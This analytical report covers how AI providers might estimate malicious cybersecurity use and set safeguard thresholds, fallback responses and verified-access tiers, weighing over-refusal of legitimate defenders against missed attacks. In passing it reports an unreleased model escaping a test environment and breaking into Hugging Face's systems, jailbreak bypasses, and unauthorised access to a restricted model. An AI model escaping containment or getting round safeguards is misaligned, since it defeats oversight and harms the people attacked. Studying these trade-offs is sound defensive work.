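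The analyst first converts every source to the same unit and population, then states the factor by which each could be wrong, allowing for both bias and sampling error. One simple rule is to weight each source by 1 divided by the square of the logarithm of that factor. The first two estimates below are invented, and the third is the middle result of the bottom-up count of attackers and defenders.

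| Source | Estimate | Could be wrong by a factor of | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score-based sample | 0.3% | 3 | 4.4 |
| Corrected flag rate | 0.5% | 4 | 2.8 |
| Bottom-up count | 1.3% | 50 | 0.35 |

The weighted average of the logarithms corresponds to 0.39%, with a range from 0.17% to 0.90%. The bottom-up count gets less than 5% of the total weight and hardly affects the result. The factors should be published with the result because they are judgements. An analyst who trusted the count more would get a higher figure.

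That range holds only if the sources' errors are independent. The first two may share labellers, and if those labellers overlook half the attackers, both estimates will be too low by a factor of two. Allowing for a shared error of up to a factor of two in either direction widens the range to between 0.13% and 1.2%.

Ban counts only set a floor, so they shouldn't go into the average, but the analyst can use them to cut off the part of the distribution below that floor. When the direction of a source's bias is known, as with capture-recapture using detectors that catch the same easy cases, the analyst should shift the estimate towards the likely truth as well as give it a larger factor.

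Averaging also fails when precise sources contradict each other. If one gives 0.01% and another 1%, each within a factor of two, the formula gives 0.1% within a factor of about 1.6, a range that neither source supports. The sources most likely measured different things, such as all traffic and high-risk requests.

### A study that a provider could run

A provider, or an outside auditor with access to its records, could measure the base rate directly. The main unit should be the session, because a single request often reveals too little about purpose. Reviewers would label each sampled session malicious, legitimate or unclear based on its purpose, using the account's other activity as context. They could then estimate the share of accounts with malicious use by applying a second set of weights, based on how many sessions each account has.

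If the base rate is near 0.3%, reading about 10,000 security sessions from one month, chosen by score as in the example above, would be enough for a margin of around 20%. At ten minutes each, this would take one person about a year. Language models could do the first reading. Pinterest checks its AI labels against the majority vote of three people and sends a random part of each day's sample to human reviewers.

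Mistakes on legitimate sessions would still matter most. If the first reading wrongly marked 0.1% of them as malicious, the estimate would rise from 0.32% to 0.42%. Two experts should therefore check every session marked malicious, along with a random sample of the rest. The auditor should also wait for nearly all the verdicts, since difficult cases take longest and may be malicious more often.

The auditor could estimate how many careful attackers the reviewers miss by hiring testers to carry out mock attacks on their own systems through ordinary accounts. If reviewers recognised 30 of 50 such operations, their recall would be about 60%, and the 0.32% estimate would rise to 0.53%. With only 50 operations, the recall could be from 46% to 74%, and real attackers may be better or worse at hiding than the testers.

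Privacy rules are the largest practical obstacle to an audit. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* states that, by default, no employee can read the conversations Anthropic retains for business customers who previously had no retention. A small set of approved reviewers can see them only through a controlled path, for example after an automated flag, and a tamper-proof log records each access. An audit also needs unflagged sessions, so Anthropic would have to explicitly allow random selection. Anthropic also deletes most of this data after 30 days, which is too soon for evidence from victims or the police to arrive. Customers could agree to longer storage for the few sampled sessions.

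Some traffic will be unavailable for review. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a system in which employees see an alert's category and severity but not the customer's content. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a similar arrangement, in which flags go to the customer. Kovacs's *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (2026) reports that the arrangement entered public beta in November 2026. An audit could run the automated labeller inside the customer's storage, have the customer's staff check a random sample, and return only totals. Those staff might be reluctant to report a colleague, or might not recognise a thief using the company's key.

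Dobi and colleagues use their labels only for measurement, not to remove content. An AI audit should mostly follow that rule, because customers would be more willing to take part if they couldn't lose their accounts over a reviewer's doubtful judgement. But a reviewer who comes across an attack in progress can't reasonably ignore it, so the rule would need an exception for urgent harm.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) is a precedent for publishing the result. It estimated that 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and warned that small differences in measurement can change such figures significantly. A security audit should likewise publish the estimated shares of malicious sessions and accounts, each with its range and denominator. Readers would also need the definition of a security session,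 the number of unclear cases, the labellers' error rates and the share of traffic that the audit couldn't reach. The company could withhold which techniques its reviewers most often miss, since attackers would find that useful.

Repeating the audit every few months would show whether the rate was changing, if the method stayed the same. When Pinterest updates the model that scores its content, it runs the old and new versions side by side and checks that the estimates agree. An AI company that changed its labeller could likewise have both versions label the same sessions.

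## Setting classifier thresholds under an uncertain base rate

A provider has to set its classifiers' thresholds for blocking requests on the day it releases a model, without waiting for an audit. Its estimate of the base rate may then be wrong by a factor of ten or more. How much this matters depends on how harmful it is to block a legitimate request or allow a malicious one, and on what the provider can do with a suspicious request besides refusing it.

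### The cost rule

Let p be the probability that a particular request is malicious, given everything the provider knows about it. C_FP is the cost of blocking a legitimate request, and C_FN is the cost of allowing a malicious one. Blocking has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, and allowing has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Blocking is therefore cheaper when

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

This applies the general rule in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001), which is to choose the decision with the lowest expected cost. Each cost has to be the difference between the wrong decision and the right one for the same request. C_FN therefore includes only the extra damage from missing a malicious request, because the attacker might have done much of the total damage without the model.

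The probability p depends on the base rate b and on the evidence in the request. Written in odds, the rule gives the likelihood ratio that the evidence must exceed before blocking is worthwhile:

likelihood ratio needed = ((1 − b) / b) × (C_FP / C_FN)

Suppose that allowing a malicious request does a thousand times as much harm as blocking a legitimate one. The provider should then block any request that has more than about a 0.1% chance of being malicious.

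| Base rate | Likelihood ratio needed to block | Request with no evidence either way |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 10 | Allow |
| 0.1% | 1 | Borderline |
| 1% | 0.1 | Block |

At a base rate of 0.01%, the evidence must favour malice by about ten to one before the provider blocks a request. At 1%, the provider blocks even a request with no sign of malice, and should allow it only if the evidence favours innocence by ten to one. Tenfold uncertainty about the base rate is enough to reverse the default, since an analyst who thinks the rate is 0.03% would allow an unremarkable request and one who thinks it is 0.3% would block it, even if they agree about everything else.

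Overestimating C_FN tenfold shifts the threshold about as far as overestimating the base rate tenfold, and nobody has measured C_FN well either.

Before applying the rule, a developer has to convert the classifier's score to a likelihood ratio, because developers usually train classifiers on a much higher proportion of attacks than real traffic contains. If half the training examples were malicious and the scores are accurate for that mix, a score of 50% corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 1. The right cut-off would then be a score of about 91% at a base rate of 0.01%, and 9% at a base rate of 1%. Elkan proves a theorem for the alternative of keeping the usual cut-off and changing the share of legitimate examples in the training data. If missing an attack is a thousand times as bad as a false alarm, a developer who started with examples in their natural proportions would keep only one in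 every thousand legitimate examples.

### Why the mean is often enough

A fixed threshold gives a classifier a certain recall r and false positive rate f. The expected cost per request is then

cost = b × (1 − r) × C_FN + (1 − b) × f × C_FP

If the costs and error rates don't depend on the base rate, the cost at a fixed threshold is a straight line in b. The average cost over all plausible base rates is therefore the cost at their mean, and the best fixed threshold depends only on that mean. The example below compares three possible settings for one classifier. Costs are per million requests, in units of one wrongly blocked request.

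| Setting | Recall | False positive rate | Cost if b = 0.01% | Cost if b = 0.1% | Cost if b = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 60% | 0.1% | 41,000 | 401,000 | 4.0 million |
| Medium | 85% | 3% | 45,000 | 180,000 | 1.5 million |
| Strict | 95% | 15% | 155,000 | 200,000 | 650,000 |

Each setting has the lowest cost at one of the three base rates. If the provider thinks 0.01% and 1% are equally likely, the strict setting has the lowest average cost, about 400,000. A provider certain that the base rate was 0.505%, the mean of the two, would make the same choice at the same cost.

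The mean here is the ordinary average, not the midpoint on a logarithmic scale that is useful for combining sources. If the central estimate is 0.1%, with a 95% range from 0.01% to 1% and a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, the ordinary mean is about 0.2%. The medium setting has the lowest expected loss at 0.1%, but the strict one does at 0.2%. This uncertainty favours stricter blocking because the high values in the range raise the mean more than the low ones reduce it.

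### Where the result fails

The result assumes that C_FN, the cost of a missed attack, is the same whatever the base rate. Suppose again that base rates of 0.01% and 1% are equally likely, and that C_FN averages 1,000. If attackers are more dangerous when there are more of them, C_FN might be 1,800 at the high base rate and 200 at the low one. The likelihood ratio needed to block then falls from 0.20 to 0.11, even though the mean base rate hasn't changed. If a high base rate instead means many novices who do little damage, the two values of C_FN swap and the ratio rises from 0.20 to 0.91, again with the same mean base rate.

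Costs also vary from one request to the next. Elkan's *How to deal with the case when one class is rare* (2001) summarises work with Bianca Zadrozny on problems where the costs and probabilities both differ between cases and must be estimated. A request for help attacking a power station should have a lower threshold than one for help attacking a video game server, even if both are equally likely to be malicious.

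Attackers also react to the threshold. They may reword a blocked request until one version gets through, and these repeated attempts raise the malicious share of requests even if the number of attackers stays the same. Anthropic tests for this kind of retrying with an automated attacker that can call the model up to 400 times and go back to an earlier point in the conversation when the safeguards block it.

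Hiding the safeguards would make them harder to probe. Anthropic tried this with a short-lived limit on Fable 5's help with developing frontier AI models. In a statement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, the company explained that visible safeguards have to be robust because people can probe them, while invisible ones can be narrower and have very few false positives. It called its choice to hide the safeguard "the wrong tradeoff". A defender who unknowingly receives a worse answer may rely on it, which could do more harm than an open refusal.

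A provider that can revise its threshold has another reason to start strict, because it can later loosen the threshold to end mistaken blocks but can't take back an exploit that an attacker has already obtained. Anthropic told Axios in June that it was being more conservative at first and working to improve. But a strict start may also make it slower to learn how much use is malicious, since a refused request doesn't show what the user would have done with the answer.

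### Rules that don't need a base rate

A minimax rule chooses the threshold with the lowest worst-case cost. *Design of Data-Driven Mathematical Laws for Optimal Statistical Classification Systems* (2016) describes its usual solution as an equalizer rule, because it makes the expected cost the same for both groups. For a security classifier, that means

(1 − r) × C_FN = f × C_FP

The total cost is then the same at every base rate. But if a missed attack costs a thousand times as much as a false positive, the classifier would need a recall of at least 99.9%, even if it blocked every legitimate request. The rule is this extreme because it protects the provider against the possibility that all its users are attackers.

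A provider can limit the worst case to plausible base rates, such as 0.01% to 1%. All three settings in the example have their greatest loss at 1%, so a provider using minimax would choose the strict one. It would be acting as if the highest plausible base rate were true, even though that rate is often its least reliable estimate. The bottom-up count of attackers and defenders put the malicious share of requests as high as 58%, and a provider that took this as its worst case would block nearly everything.

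Minimax works even less well when the costs are uncertain. *Minimax Classifier for Uncertain Costs* (2012) points out that costs and base rates look interchangeable in the formula but behave differently, because the shares of malicious and legitimate cases must add up to one and the two costs need not. Unlike a base rate, which can't exceed 100%, the cost of a cyberattack has no obvious upper limit.

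Another option is to fix one error rate. Alfano and colleagues set their detectors' thresholds on benign examples, with a target false positive rate of 1% in one version. The actual rate was sometimes lower. One language model gave whole-number scores from 0 to 100, so many examples had the same score, and it flagged only 23 of 3,846 benign traces (0.6%).

A classifier can easily achieve a low false positive rate by flagging almost nothing. *SkillGate* (2026) tested tools that look for malicious files among the add-on instructions for coding agents. One tool wrongly flagged 0.73% of 1,500 benign files, slightly fewer than SkillGate's own 1.13%, but at that setting it missed more than four in five malicious files.

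The measured false positive rate also depends on which benign examples are used. If security is 4% of traffic and nearly all false positives fall on it, a 1% false positive rate across all traffic means the classifier blocks about a quarter of security requests. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) tests Google's cyber-misuse detectors separately on ordinary prompts unrelated to security and on harmless security requests that superficially resemble attacks. A provider that sets its threshold using only ordinary prompts could seriously underestimate how often it blocks defenders.

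A provider can instead fix recall first and accept whatever false positive rate results, which seems sensible when a single miss could be disastrous. The number of wrong blocks per additional catch still depends on the base rate. Moving from the medium to the strict setting blocks about 120,000 more legitimate requests per million. At a base rate of 1%, it also catches 1,000 more malicious requests, or one for every 120 wrong blocks. At 0.01%, it catches only ten more, or one for every 12,000 wrong blocks. If a miss does as much harm as 1,000 wrong blocks, the strict setting is worth using at the 1% base rate but not at 0.01%.

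### When a better estimate is worth paying for

*Minimax Classifier for Uncertain Costs* notes that a fixed classifier's cost, plotted against the base rate, is a straight line, while the lowest achievable cost is a curve that bends downwards and touches that line only where the classifier is the best choice. The gap between the line and the curve is what the provider loses by not knowing the base rate.

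In the example, the medium setting has a lower expected loss than the loose one once the base rate exceeds about 0.012%, and the strict setting becomes the best of the three above about 0.12%. If the plausible range is 0.3% to 1%, the strict setting is best throughout, so a more precise estimate wouldn't change the decision. If 0.01% and 1% are equally likely, knowing which is true would reduce the expected loss by 14%, which is equivalent to about 57,000 fewer wrong blocks per million requests.

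An imperfect audit saves much less. If it identifies the right base rate 90% of the time, a low result still leaves a 10% chance that the base rate is 1%, so the provider can safely loosen its classifier only to the medium setting. The saving drops from 57,000 to about 5,400. A provider that trusted the audit completely and switched to the loose setting would do worse than with no audit.

Improving the classifier may be a better investment than an audit. Halving the strict setting's false positive rate, from 15% to 7.5%, would save about 75,000 per million requests, more than perfect knowledge of the base rate would, and it would help whatever the base rate is. But an audit would also provide reviewed sessions that can be used to train the classifier and find its mistakes.

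### The safety margin on Fable 5

Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026 with a much larger safety margin than any of its earlier models. Anthropic explains that the classifiers were meant to stop clearly harmful requests, such as building an exploit chain, and ambiguous ones, such as searching for vulnerabilities. The margin extended this to requests that were probably harmless but had a small chance of being harmful, so only requests that looked very clearly safe got through.

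The cost rule can justify such a margin. If one in 5,000 requests in the margin is malicious, blocking all of them makes sense when a miss does at least 5,000 times as much harm as a wrong block. Anthropic's posts on the margin give neither the malicious share nor the ratio of harms, so outsiders can't check whether the margin was the right size.

Anthropic also wanted a wide margin to limit the harm when the classifier fails, which a rule for single requests doesn't take into account. Many jailbreaks are narrow and only slightly shift what a user can get from the model. With a wide margin, a minor jailbreak lets through some of the probably harmless requests, while the dangerous ones remain blocked.

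Speed was another consideration. Anthropic had kept models of Fable 5's class from the general public since April because of their hacking ability. It said in the launch announcement that it tuned the safeguards conservatively to release the model both safely and quickly. Waiting for more precise classifiers would have spared some defenders false positives, but everyone else would have waited longer for the model.

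Anthropic tightened the safeguards again in July, when it added the classifier that flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often. In the bypass that prompted this change, Fable 5 found several software vulnerabilities for Amazon's researchers and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The US government imposed the export controls that took the model offline after learning of the researchers' report.

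By Anthropic's account, the harm from this bypass was small. Less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight other models that Anthropic tested, including the fallback model, Opus 4.8, could produce the same demonstration. If C_FN is only the additional harm from these requests, it was probably too low to justify many false positives. The decision makes more sense if a stricter classifier helped to get the model back online. Anthropic doesn't describe the classifier as a condition for lifting the controls, but it developed the classifier in close cooperation with the government, and Fable 5 might have stayed offline without it.

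The same comparison with other models means that C_FN for any particular task should fall over time. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks, published in July, illustrates this with Log4Shell. This severe flaw in widely used software became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover the flaw at that time would rate as serious, but it would score zero today because every scanner can already find the flaw.

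Sources disagree on how far other models have caught up. *Anthropic's Fable and the State of AI* (Schneier on Security, 2026) reports that a Prague company reproduced the few Mythos capabilities that outsiders could verify, using a much smaller model and better software around it. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, is more cautious, describing open-weight models as speeding up the work of expert attackers but unable to run fully automated campaigns on request. If Lawfare is right, blocking a request might make little difference to an expert but a lot to a novice.

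The later releases fit the cost rule reasonably well. Anthropic gave Fable 5.1 a wider margin than Opus 5 because Fable 5.1 is better at hacking, which raises C_FN. Anthropic also cut security interventions by around 60% while catching all of its harmful test examples. Raising the threshold alone would normally have reduced recall, so most of the improvement probably came from a better classifier and the decision to allow vulnerability searches in source code.

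### The practitioners' case

Security practitioners objected to the Fable 5 safeguards from the first week. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* quotes Valentina Palmiotti, head of offensive research at IBM's X-Force, as saying the model rejected anything even "tangentially cyber related", including reading a blog post. Matt Suiche, a security veteran, found that asking it to "write secure code" triggered the safeguards. Anthropic lists secure coding as benign, so this was a false positive even by the company's narrow definition.

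The biology filters had similar trouble. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* describes how its author asked "What is protein?" and was switched to the weaker model, though the same question worked normally soon after.

Varin Khera, one of the practitioners quoted by Mitchell, made the more serious complaint that the safeguards lock security professionals out precisely when they most need the model. Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty* makes the same argument about live incidents, where each refusal forces an analyst to work by hand while the attacker loses no time. In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts many open-weight models. Forkast reports that the commercial models Hugging Face's investigators tried could not distinguish the investigation from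 the attack. The team switched to GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that it could run itself.

Wrong blocks during emergencies can greatly raise the average harm from a false positive. Suppose a wrong block usually does 1 unit of harm but does 500 during an emergency, and that 1% of wrong blocks happen in emergencies. The average is then about 6 units, and the likelihood ratio needed to block rises sixfold. If the base rate is 0.1% and a miss does 1,000 units of harm, an unremarkable request goes from borderline to clearly allowed.

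Other critics doubt that the safeguards stop attackers at all. Charles Guillemet of Ledger, which makes hardware wallets for cryptocurrency, told Mitchell that language model safeguards fail against "even the laziest adversary" and that attackers had had equivalent capability for months. Either claim, if true, would reduce the benefit of blocking. Melissa Bischoping of the security company Tanium took the milder view that guardrails keep honest users from making big mistakes but won't stop a determined attacker, so they should be one layer of defence among several.

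Anthropic's tests are a fairly good answer to Guillemet. Its bug bounty produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of testing. In an outside partner's test, Fable 5 complied with none of the harmful single requests, with or without 30 publicly known jailbreaks. A lazy adversary would probably have failed, but a patient one might have succeeded, since the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief initial test. Anthropic says it aims to make the remaining jailbreaks slow and costly enough that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale.

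The reply to Khera is weaker. Anthropic correctly argues that an answer from Opus 4.8 is far better than a refusal, but a defender under attack may need the stronger model. A general threshold can't solve this, because attackers can claim an emergency as easily as defenders can.

Wrongly blocked requests mostly harm defenders, and missed attacks mostly harm people who may never have used the model. The provider bears only part of either harm, so it has no special claim to know how to weigh one against the other. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, says that deciding which trade-offs are acceptable requires input from security experts and policymakers as well as developers.

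### Responses short of refusal

So far the choice has been between allowing a request and blocking it. Providers have cheaper responses, and each should have its own threshold. If a response costs legitimate users more than a milder one but prevents more harm, it is worth using when

odds of malice > extra cost to a legitimate user / extra harm prevented

The harm values below are invented. Refusing a legitimate request does 1 unit of harm, and answering a malicious one does 1,000. The ban prevents the harm from ten malicious requests.

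| Response | Cost to a legitimate user | Harm prevented if malicious | Use when the probability of malice is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer, review later | 0.01 | 100 | 0.01% |
| Fallback to a weaker model | 0.2 | 900 | 0.02% |
| Refusal | 1 | 1,000 | 0.8% |
| Account ban | 9,000 | 10,000 | 50% |

With these numbers, fallback is the right response for any probability between 0.02% and 0.8%, so analysts whose estimates differ thirtyfold could still agree on how to handle the same request. When the only options were to allow or refuse, a tenfold difference was enough to reverse the decision. Adding fallback therefore makes errors in the estimated base rate less harmful.

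The benefit of fallback depends on the weaker model being less useful to attackers. Anthropic reports that its classifiers fired consistently across its security tests of Fable 5.1, so the model performed nearly the same on them as Opus 4.8. An attacker loses only the difference between the two models. If fallback prevented only 10% of the harm, it would be no better than a later review and would burden legitimate users more.

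Later review can catch patterns that are not visible in any single request. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a user who sends many queries in an hour about increasingly specific exploit techniques, none of which triggers a filter. It also warns that manual review is slow and that automated monitoring may flag harmless research or intrude on privacy. Review does not stop a fast attack, so the 100 in the table would be too high for a request that produces a working exploit at once.

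A ban needs much stronger evidence because a customer banned by mistake can lose weeks of work, but account histories can supply that evidence. If an account sends ten independent requests that are each twice as common among attackers as among legitimate users, the combined likelihood ratio is 1,024, which raises the probability of malice from 0.1% to about 50%, just enough for a ban. But requests from one account are rarely independent. A penetration tester on a week-long job may send ten suspicious requests for the same innocent reason, in which case they should count as little more than one. Before banning such an account, a provider could ask its owner for proof of authorisation, which would disrupt an honest tester's work far less than a ban.

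## Verified access and the costs and benefits of restriction

A criminal and a tester with a signed contract can send the same request, so no threshold based on the request alone will treat both properly. Verified access, in which a provider confirms who some of its users are, partly avoids this problem. It divides users into two groups with different base rates of malicious use, so the provider can set a separate threshold for each.

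### Splitting the population

Suppose that 1% of a million security sessions are malicious, and that verification covers 30% of the legitimate sessions and 2% of the malicious ones.

| Group | Legitimate sessions | Malicious sessions | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 990,000 | 10,000 | 1% |
| Verified | 297,000 | 200 | 0.07% |
| Unverified | 693,000 | 9,800 | 1.4% |

Verification has a likelihood ratio of 2% divided by 30%, or 1 to 15, which makes it strong evidence that a user is legitimate. Lack of verification has a ratio of only 1.4 to 1, so it is very weak evidence of malice.

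If a missed attack does 1,000 times as much harm as a wrong block, then under the cost rule the provider should block a verified user's request only when the evidence in it favours malice by at least about 1.5 to 1. It should block an unverified user's request unless the evidence favours innocence by at least about 14 to 1.

Verified users often get a stronger model, so each missed attack among them does more harm. If a miss does five times as much harm in the verified group, the ratio needed to block falls from 1.5 to 0.3, and an unremarkable request goes from allowed to blocked. The benefit also depends on how well the checks work. If 20% of malicious sessions passed them instead of 2%, the base rates would be 0.67% and 1.1%, and there would be little reason to treat the groups differently.

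### The programmes at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot in February 2026 and now runs it under the name Daybreak, with two tiers called Blue and Red. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has had three tiers since October. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that the company's generally available models block most security work, so professionals who need more access have to apply.

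| Tier | Who can apply | Main checks | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Identity or organisation review; individuals need a paid plan and a hardware security key | Fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol and Luna |
| Daybreak Red | Mainly organisations | Separate approval | Fewer refusals on GPT-6 Astra; GPT-5.6-Cyber |
| Anthropic Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Identity or business check; description of the work; secure logins | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities |
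| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations | Proof of testing work or a security programme; background checks on staff | Penetration testing, exploit development |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations | In-depth review with the US government | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure |

OpenAI's most capable security model, GPT-6 Cyber, requires a further approval beyond Red. According to OpenAI, customers must also connect to it from an approved internet address. Anthropic's tiers include its Mythos models. The company keeps enrolled users' data to look for misuse, but exempts some organisations. It aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and Red Team Access within two weeks, though high demand is currently delaying Red Team decisions.

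No tier removes every restriction. In May, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compared responses to requests about a published flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. The default model declined to write a working exploit, while the same model with trusted access wrote one. When the user asked to run the exploit against a live site, the trusted access version declined and only the specialised model, GPT‑5.5‑Cyber, did so. The published request included no proof that the user had permission to attack the site. A provider that verifies users still mostly relies on them to stay within their authorisation. Anthropic, for example, asks in-house red teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance.

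OpenAI's tests show that access tiers can greatly change how many security requests a model completes. GPT-6 Astra completed 2.4% of requests to create a proof-of-concept exploit with standard safeguards and 92% with Blue's settings. Its completion rate for red-teaming tasks rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. Blue users can't currently get those results from Astra, because it keeps its standard safeguards in that tier. Even in Blue, the most dangerous techniques remain largely unavailable. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of requests for advanced techniques, such as chains of exploits, by default and 2.0% under Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which requires Red, completed 95.0%.

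Enrolment still seems small. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) reports thousands of defenders at 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces in September. Anthropic doesn't appear to publish a total for its verification programme. Its earlier scheme, Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Mythos from April, had about 200 members in June. Those members are now moving to Specialized Access.

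If OpenAI's "thousands" meant 10,000 people, that would be 0.2% of the 5 million security staff and bug hunters assumed in the middle case of the bottom-up count. This is far below the 30% of legitimate sessions in the example, although enrolled users probably send many more requests than average. For now, verification may barely change the base rate among everyone else.

### Stricter rules for suspicious accounts

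A provider can also apply stricter limits to users who look more dangerous than average. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra with a second, more conservative refusal boundary that OpenAI can switch on for accounts it assesses as higher risk. For these accounts, the model refuses most of the dual-use requests it would normally answer, and OpenAI considers more of the surrounding activity in its monitoring. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) presents this as protection against attackers who spread their work over several conversations.

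A stricter model is appropriate when the evidence is too weak to justify a ban. In the earlier example, suspicious logins raised the chance of malice only to 29%. If the model refused to help accounts with such logins develop exploits, the legitimate users among them would still get most of the help they wanted.

OpenAI's other responses range from extra monitoring to a ban, and include prompting the user to apply for trusted access. The prompt gives wrongly suspected defenders a way to show that they are legitimate. It could also produce useful evidence, since attackers are probably less willing to identify themselves.

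Restrictions could produce misleading evidence that seems to justify them. OpenAI lists repeated attempts at exploit chaining among the behaviour that can lead to enforcement. A frustrated tester who rewords a refused request five times could look like an attacker trying to get around the safeguards. Stricter restrictions would then cause more refusals, more rewording and more apparent evidence of malice.

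### Thieves, insiders and people who can't verify

Verified accounts attract thieves because they have fewer restrictions. In the example, the verified group has only 200 malicious sessions. If one thief used a stolen key to run 2,000 more, the group's base rate would rise from 0.07% to 0.74%.

This is why both companies check account security as well as identity. OpenAI requires individual members to use a physical security key, which is much harder to steal remotely than a password. Anthropic currently requires Defense Access customers to replace their API keys at least every seven days, and from December 15 it will stop accepting API keys in that tier. Under the seven-day rule, the criminals who used one victim's key for about three weeks would have lost access within a week, unless they could also steal the replacement.

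Dishonest insiders are harder to stop because their accounts are genuine. Anthropic limits Red Team Access to 75 users per organisation and Specialized Access to 25. If one security worker in 1,000 would misuse such access, a team of 75 would have a 7% chance of including at least one potential misuser, and a team of 25 about 2.5%. But 2,000 teams of 75 would include about 150 potential misusers, so capping team size can't keep misuse rare if the number of teams grows without limit.

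Background checks can screen out criminals only if there is something to find. The extortionist who claimed to have collected bounties on HackerOne might have passed a check of identity and past work. But the checks may still deter some criminals who would pass, because every attack is riskier for them once they have shown a passport and taken a live selfie.

Unauthorized users can also gain access through business partners. The blog post *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026) says that members of a Discord group reached Anthropic's restricted Mythos model by guessing its web address and using a contractor's access. Verification checks can also fail. OpenAI removed some individuals from Daybreak Blue after finding a technical error in its verification process, and asked them to apply again.

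Many legitimate users will never be verified. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region and rejects applicants under 18, so a 17-year-old who practises for hacking competitions can't join. Individuals can't apply for Anthropic's two higher tiers. Anthropic may also turn down an organisation because a government could compel it to hand over access, or because it mainly serves military, intelligence or police customers. Other people could qualify but don't want to give an AI company their identity documents.

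These users may face stricter treatment as verification spreads. If verification covered 90% of legitimate sessions and still only 2% of malicious ones, 9% of the remaining sessions would be malicious. The remaining legitimate users would be no more dangerous than before, but a provider that followed the cost rule would block them more often.

Providers can give such users a model's results without direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the risk is much lower when people receive only predefined outputs, such as a patch or an alert, and can't steer the model. Anthropic's Claude Security product uses Mythos in this way to scan a customer's code. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which security firms use the model and their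 customers get the findings.

This is a good compromise for a water company with no security staff, but it is less useful to an independent researcher who wants to test an unusual idea. Some risk also remains, because a list of flaws in widely used open-source code is valuable to an attacker even if the product never writes an exploit. The product therefore has to control whose code it scans.

### What a block actually prevents

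The benefit of blocking an attacker is the uplift the attacker loses:

harm prevented = expected harm with the model − expected harm with the attacker's next best option

Suppose an attacker would do $100,000 of damage on average with the blocked model, $90,000 with an open-weight model and $60,000 with no AI at all. Blocking prevents $40,000 of damage if the attacker gives up on AI, but only $10,000 if the attacker switches to the open-weight model. If half of attackers switch, blocking prevents an average of $25,000 per attacker, a quarter of the damage they would have done with the blocked model.

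Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all restrict their most capable configurations for hacking. An attacker turned away by one will probably meet similar checks at the others, so rival services limit this effect less than they otherwise would. Open-weight models are a larger problem because nobody can restrict them after release.

The uplift from today's best models will also shrink as others catch up. In June, Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models in Mythos's class within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 150 organizations in more than 15 countries*. Only three months later, OpenAI rated Astra's hacking ability as Critical, the highest level in its framework, though it released the model with safeguards. If freely available models matched a restricted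 one after nine months, the restriction would prevent nine months of uplift. Flaws that defenders fixed during that time would stay fixed, so part of the benefit would last longer.

Alternatives also reduce the harm of blocking defenders. A defender who can switch to an open-weight model loses only some time and the difference in quality. If alternatives halved what attackers and defenders each lose from being blocked, the right threshold would stay the same. In practice, alternatives probably help attackers more, because many companies limit which models their staff may use and criminals don't have such rules.

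### What defenders gain and lose

AI companies have good evidence that their strongest models find serious flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a flaw in the OpenBSD operating system that had gone undetected for 27 years, and another in the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had missed five million times. Tolomia (2026), in *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners*, reported that Glasswing members had found more than 10,000 high or critical flaws by early summer. 三村 (2026), in *Anthropic、Cyber Verification Programを拡張*, reported for a Japanese security news site that the programme had found more than 129,000 verified vulnerabilities of all kinds by October.

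OpenAI reports similar results. GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that its developer, Mozilla, classed as high severity, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026). A customer with early access to GPT-5.6-Cyber said the model took less than a day to finish work that earlier models hadn't resolved after weeks of occasional attempts.

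The models' developers and approved partners achieved these successes while restrictions were in force, so the successes are weak evidence of how much work the restrictions prevented everyone else from doing. Astra's 2.4% completion rate for proof-of-concept exploits suggests that an unverified defender loses nearly all help with that task. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders were facing high refusal rates across the leading models. Neither source measures how many flaws remained unfixed as a result.

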